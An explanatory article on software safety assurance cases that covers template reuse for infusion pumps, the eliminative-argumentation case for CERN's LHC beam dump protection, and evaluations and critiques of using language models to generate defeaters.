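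The software reruns the alarm query and finds the new alarm, which has no argument beneath it. It marks the split by alarm state as "revise" for the new products and "reuse" for the old ones. The old model-checking result for the dose-rate alarm is still valid for existing pumps without a display. Existing pumps with a display need a recheck because their model has changed and the model checker has no way to determine whether an old result is still valid. Engineers can keep the evidence about the formula and the tools because it doesn't depend on the pump model.

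This is more informative than a single warning for the whole family, since a manufacturer could release the update for the unaffected pumps first. The article describes a general procedure for reapplying templates, but the software doesn't have it yet. The researchers wrote one just for the combination of templates in this example.

The 2025 safety claim is also narrower than the 2024 one. It requires only that the pump isn't giving a dose immediately after an alarm, and its formula covers only the next state. A pump that paused for one step and then resumed the infusion with the alarm still active would satisfy the 2025 claim but violate the 2024 one.

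## The 2023 manifesto, the Large Hadron Collider case and AI-generated doubts

Lean can confirm that a set of subgoals implies a goal, but it can't identify a hazard that an engineer forgot. Since 2023, Chechik and her collaborators have explored two ways to help engineers find such omissions. One is to learn from records of how engineers develop assurance cases, and the other is to ask a language model why an argument might be wrong.

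### A proposal to learn from engineers' work

Menghi, Viger and colleagues (2023) set out the first idea in *Assurance Case Development as Data*, a five-page manifesto for the new-ideas track of a software engineering conference. Two of the six authors, Chris Rees and Jeff Joyce, work at Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian consultancy that assesses the safety of complex software.

Engineers design, analyze and refine an assurance case over many rounds until they have enough evidence, producing a lot of data. The manifesto proposes to monitor this work, treat the assurance cases as data, and learn suggestions that help engineers design safer systems. It describes a research direction and doesn't report results.

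The collaborators have since collected data of this kind in one project, an assurance case for CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC). They logged the developers' activity, including 2,543 additions, modifications and removals of elements. They hope software can learn from such logs to warn engineers when an argument omits a dependency between two parts of a system. But *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) still describes learning from the log as a plan.

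The idea is therefore untested, and one log from a handful of people is very little to learn from. A log also includes engineers' mistakes, so software trained on it could imitate their habits without learning which ones lead to safer systems. To find that out, researchers would need to connect the logs to outcomes such as assessors' findings or later accidents. That would be difficult because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their assurance cases confidential.

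### Writing doubts into the argument

The LHC accelerates two beams of particles in opposite directions around 27-kilometer rings. Each beam has as much energy as an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots, so a beam that strays from its path can badly damage the machine. A machine protection system monitors for problems and, when necessary, diverts the beams into graphite blocks, an operation called a beam dump.

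The system has 400 microseconds to get the beams out after a failure. About 4,000 monitors around the rings look for lost particles and must report a problem within 80 microseconds. An interlock then takes up to 120 microseconds to process the report and pass it on, and the dump itself takes up to 178. In the worst case the total is

80 + 120 + 178 = 378 microseconds,

which leaves 22 to spare.

Millet, Diemert and colleagues (2023) first presented the assurance case for this system in *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*. Three engineers from Critical Systems Labs and a doctoral student from Toronto built the case from public documents. They used the consultancy's own editor, Socrates, instead of MMINT-A, and didn't use established argument templates, which are harder to apply to a one-of-a-kind machine than to a car.

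Their method, eliminative argumentation, responds to a common criticism of assurance cases. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, describe the traditional case as a positive argument for its top claim. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson argues that this encourages confirmation bias, because engineers who start by presuming a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to ignore evidence that it isn't.

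Eliminative argumentation extends GSN with defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim, inference or piece of evidence may be wrong. Engineers must either answer each defeater with further argument and evidence or leave it in the diagram as a residual risk.

One claim in the LHC case is that the interlock will tell the dump system to act in less than 100 microseconds. A defeater beneath it begins with "unless" and describes damage to the cable loop that carries the message. The engineers answer that the loop has a backup and is designed to fail safely. A healthy loop carries a constant 10 MHz signal, and the dump system treats the loss of that signal as a request to dump the beams, so a cut cable triggers a dump instead of preventing one. (The 2025 article doesn't explain how the claim's limit of 100 microseconds fits with the 120 it gives elsewhere for the interlock. A reviewer could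 reasonably record that as another defeater.)

Defeaters also helped the team connect parts of the argument that different people had written. One engineer claimed that the dump system's absorbers could safely take any lost particles. The claim might be false if the beam were abnormally dense, and the dump system cannot control the beam's density. The team recorded this doubt, then answered it by pointing to a colleague's argument about the monitors. They added six such cross-references between branches, all beneath defeaters.

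### What CERN's experts confirmed

Critics also complain that there is little evidence that assurance cases help. Viger and colleagues cite Ibrahim Habli and others, who found no systematic evaluation of when, how and why the methods help in practice. The 2025 article is an attempt to supply some of this evidence.

The finished case has 506 elements, 105 of them defeaters, and took 91.9 workdays to build, including time spent learning how the system works. The team sorted the defeaters by how well the public documents addressed them. Three senior CERN experts then reviewed the list and the argument, and the team reclassified 27 defeaters in response to their comments.

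| Treatment in the public documents | Before CERN's review | After |
|---|---|---|
| Precise account of the doubt and its mitigation | 13 | 23 |
| Detailed account, but the mitigation is not simple or obvious | 50 | 57 |
| Risk addressed, but not in detail | 24 | 14 |
| Scenario not explored | 6 | 3 |
| Risk not mitigated | 9 | 7 |
| Not a relevant risk | 3 | 1 |

The main finding is that ten defeaters remained in the "not explored" and "not mitigated" rows. CERN's experts confirmed that all ten were relevant, and the public documents didn't cover them in detail. The experts agreed with the team on all 102 defeaters it had called relevant, which gives a precision of 1. They identified six more that the team had missed, which gives a recall of 102/108, or 0.94. The team had dismissed two of the six as irrelevant and written three as claims, and the last was new.

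The recall figure is probably too high, because the experts were reviewing a finished argument and added what they noticed. The 108 doubts don't include any that neither group thought of. A better estimate would have required CERN's experts to list their own doubts before seeing the team's.

The ten defeaters are also weaker evidence than they seem. CERN may know things that its public documents leave out, and the experts had ready answers to five other doubts that the team put in the same two rows. The article doesn't say that any of the ten surprised CERN or led it to change the machine.

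Viger and colleagues call the cost negligible next to the roughly $200 million spent on the protection system, but almost any review would look cheap by that standard. A fairer test would give another team the same 92 days and an established method such as failure mode analysis, in which engineers work through the ways each part can fail. The researchers made no such comparisons. They also didn't compare eliminative argumentation with plain GSN, so the results can't show whether writing down defeaters reduces confirmation bias.

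Three of the article's eight authors work at CERN, and three, including Viger, are affiliated with Critical Systems Labs, which develops Socrates. The consultancy had audited parts of the protection system between 2009 and 2012, so the team knew more than a newcomer could learn from the documents. However, the researchers published the entire case, which is rare for one of this size, so outsiders can check it.

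### Asking a language model for defeaters

Engineers still have to think of the defeaters themselves, and the person who wrote an argument may not notice what it overlooks. In a 2023 position paper, *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI*, the group proposed using AI to help. The method, AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation (AI-EA), has four main steps.

1. An engineer gives a language model a fragment of the assurance case and background on the system.
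2. The prompts ask for both generic doubts and doubts specific to the fragment.
3. The model returns a list of defeaters. Each should state what the flaw is, where in the argument it occurs and why it matters.
4. Engineers review the list and decide which defeaters to add to the case. They then answer those or leave them as residual risks.

The three-part format is meant to prevent empty warnings. Viger gives the example of a warning that the case for an adaptive cruise control system, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe distance from the car ahead, might have an unconsidered factor. Nobody could refute or act on that. A better defeater describes a specific problem, that the case doesn't consider incorrect sensor inputs, and names the claim about test objectives that this undermines.

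In a 2024 paper, Viger and colleagues tested AI-EA on the LHC case and an industrial case for adaptive cruise control. The model generated 171 defeaters, and the developers of the two cases confirmed about 43 of them (25%) as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument. About 52% gave concrete information in all three parts, and only about 5% were so irrelevant or incoherent that an engineer couldn't repair them.

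The 52% depends on fairly subjective ratings. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, reanalyzed the scores that two reviewers gave each part: 0 for missing, 1 for generic and 2 for specific and reasonable. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If *a* is the observed rate of agreement and *c* is the rate expected by chance, then

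*κ* = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the "why" part of the cruise control defeaters, the reviewers agreed 56% of the time, slightly less than the 57% expected by chance, so kappa was about −0.02. The highest kappa for any part of either case was 0.44.

Rohlinger and colleagues trained a classifier to score defeaters automatically and report an average F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.84. But when they compared it with each reviewer separately on the disputed defeaters, it scored only 0.43 to 0.69. Because the classifier learned from the reviewers' ratings, it can at best predict how a reviewer would score a defeater, which doesn't establish whether the doubt is justified.

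The group also ran a user study in which eight practitioners used AI-EA while developing assurance cases. They added about 32% of the generated defeaters to their cases and found the tool especially useful as a check after their own first pass.

This 32% isn't evidence of improvement over the earlier 25%, because the two studies measured different decisions. In the 2024 test, developers judged doubts about cases they had already built, and may have rejected a sensible doubt because another part of the case answered it. In the user study, practitioners chose what to include in a case they were still writing, and may have added a minor doubt because it was easy to answer. Neither figure measures whether the resulting system was safer.

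The 2024 test used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Viger didn't name the model used in the user study in the talk. Most published methods for creating assurance cases with language models also use OpenAI's GPT series, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025). Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, so these results are a poor guide to how AI-EA would perform today, but the group doesn't appear to have published a test on a newer model. The group did release software for rerunning the experiment, but a new test would need different assurance cases because the LHC argument and all 171 rated defeaters are online and may be in newer models' training data.

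### NASA researchers' objections

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) of NASA's Langley Research Center reviewed 14 works on the subject, six of them about generating defeaters. They concluded that no study had shown the methods to be effective.

They criticize the common practice of testing whether a model can reproduce an argument or a list of defeaters that people wrote earlier. The examples are often small and come from academic papers, which the model may have seen in training. This criticism applies less to AI-EA, because developers judged the defeaters on their merits and practitioners used the tool in their own work.

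Other objections do apply. Graydon and Lehman ask what a language model offers that a simpler aid doesn't. If it has learned common patterns of defeaters, engineers could perhaps use a checklist of those patterns instead. None of AI-EA's reported results compare it with a checklist. Graydon and Lehman also point out that many published defeaters are just failure conditions, such as a loss of power, which ordinary safety analysis should already find. The damaged cable loop in the LHC case is arguably an example.

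Their main concern is how the tool changes people's work. Checking a model's output is a different task from thinking through an argument, and nobody knows how well engineers do the checking. The thinking is the hard part, and engineers may be tempted to do less of it when a tool automates the work.

Robin Bloomfield, who develops assurance methods, raised a similar question at the same 2025 meeting. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025), he distinguishes between people who produce good cases because they struggle and people who do so despite struggling. If engineers come to understand their system by struggling, a tool that removes the struggle could make the case worse, even if every defeater it lists is sensible.

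### False doubt and false confidence

The group argues that finding defeaters is a relatively safe use of a language model. When a model writes part of an argument, it may include made-up evidence and make people confident in a false claim. In Viger's example, a model generates an argument for an engineer that a car can brake safely at night because of its infrared sensors, when the car has none. A made-up defeater creates false doubt instead, which makes engineers too cautious. Viger also says that AI-EA should support manual work and not replace it.

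This is a good answer for any single defeater. One doubt the model generated about the LHC was that the machine relies totally on its monitors to detect dangerous beam losses. An engineer who knows the system can reply that the interlock has about 200 connections to other equipment, and that a fault there can trigger a dump before the monitors detect anything. Even if the doubt is exaggerated, checking it takes little time.

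The answer is less convincing for the list as a whole. If engineers treat the list as complete, a serious doubt that the model missed will stay out of the case, and they will be overconfident. Mitigating defeaters is also supposed to increase confidence in the argument. A team that easily answers 20 false doubts from a model may therefore feel that it has tested the case thoroughly, even if none of them concerned the case's weakest point.

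About 23% of the defeaters in the user study came only from the practitioners, and about 30% came only from the model. If both figures are shares of the same total, the practitioners and the model both found the remaining 47%, which means the practitioners found about 70% in all and the model about 77%. Together they found more defeaters than either did alone, which supports Viger's view that the two complement each other.

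But if the practitioners had relied only on the model, they would have lost the 23% of doubts that only they found. They might not have noticed, because the model's list would still have been slightly longer than theirs. With eight participants, the exact numbers mean little, and they exclude any doubts that everyone missed.

Engineers could sensibly write their own defeaters before they see the model's, which fits the practitioners' preference for using AI-EA after a first pass. This may not be enough, since people who know a second search is coming may put less effort into the first. Researchers could test this by asking two groups to search the same case unaided and telling only one that a model will check it afterwards. Chechik's group hasn't reported such an experiment, and Graydon and Lehman call for studies of this kind of human performance.

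### Recording the risks in a bow-tie diagram

The group has also proposed a bow-tie framework for documenting the risks and benefits of using a language model in an assurance task. Bow-tie diagrams, which are common in safety engineering, show an unwanted event in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Between them, engineers draw the barriers that should prevent the event or limit the harm.

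For AI-EA, the event in the middle could be the team missing a serious defeater. One cause would be engineers relying on the model's list instead of searching themselves, and the barrier would be a rule that they search first. On the right, the consequence would be a false safety claim in the finished case, with an independent assessor as the last barrier. An invented defeater would need a separate diagram, with wasted time as the main consequence.

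A team using the framework has to state which precautions it is relying on, including those missing from the "false doubt" argument. But drawing a barrier doesn't show that it works. For example, engineers whose manager requires them to search first may still skip the search when a deadline is close.

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for each defeater that records who or what raised it, when, and why the team accepted or dismissed it. An assessor could then see whether nearly all the defeaters in a case came from an AI model, or whether engineers had dismissed the model's suggestions without giving reasons. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on two example systems but haven't yet run a user study.

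The activity logs that the manifesto proposes would provide similar information without engineers having to fill in forms. They could show whether engineers added their own defeaters before or after asking the model, and whether they added fewer as they got used to the tool. Critical Systems Labs has since built AI defeater generation into Socrates, the editor used for the LHC case, so it could collect this data from working engineers.
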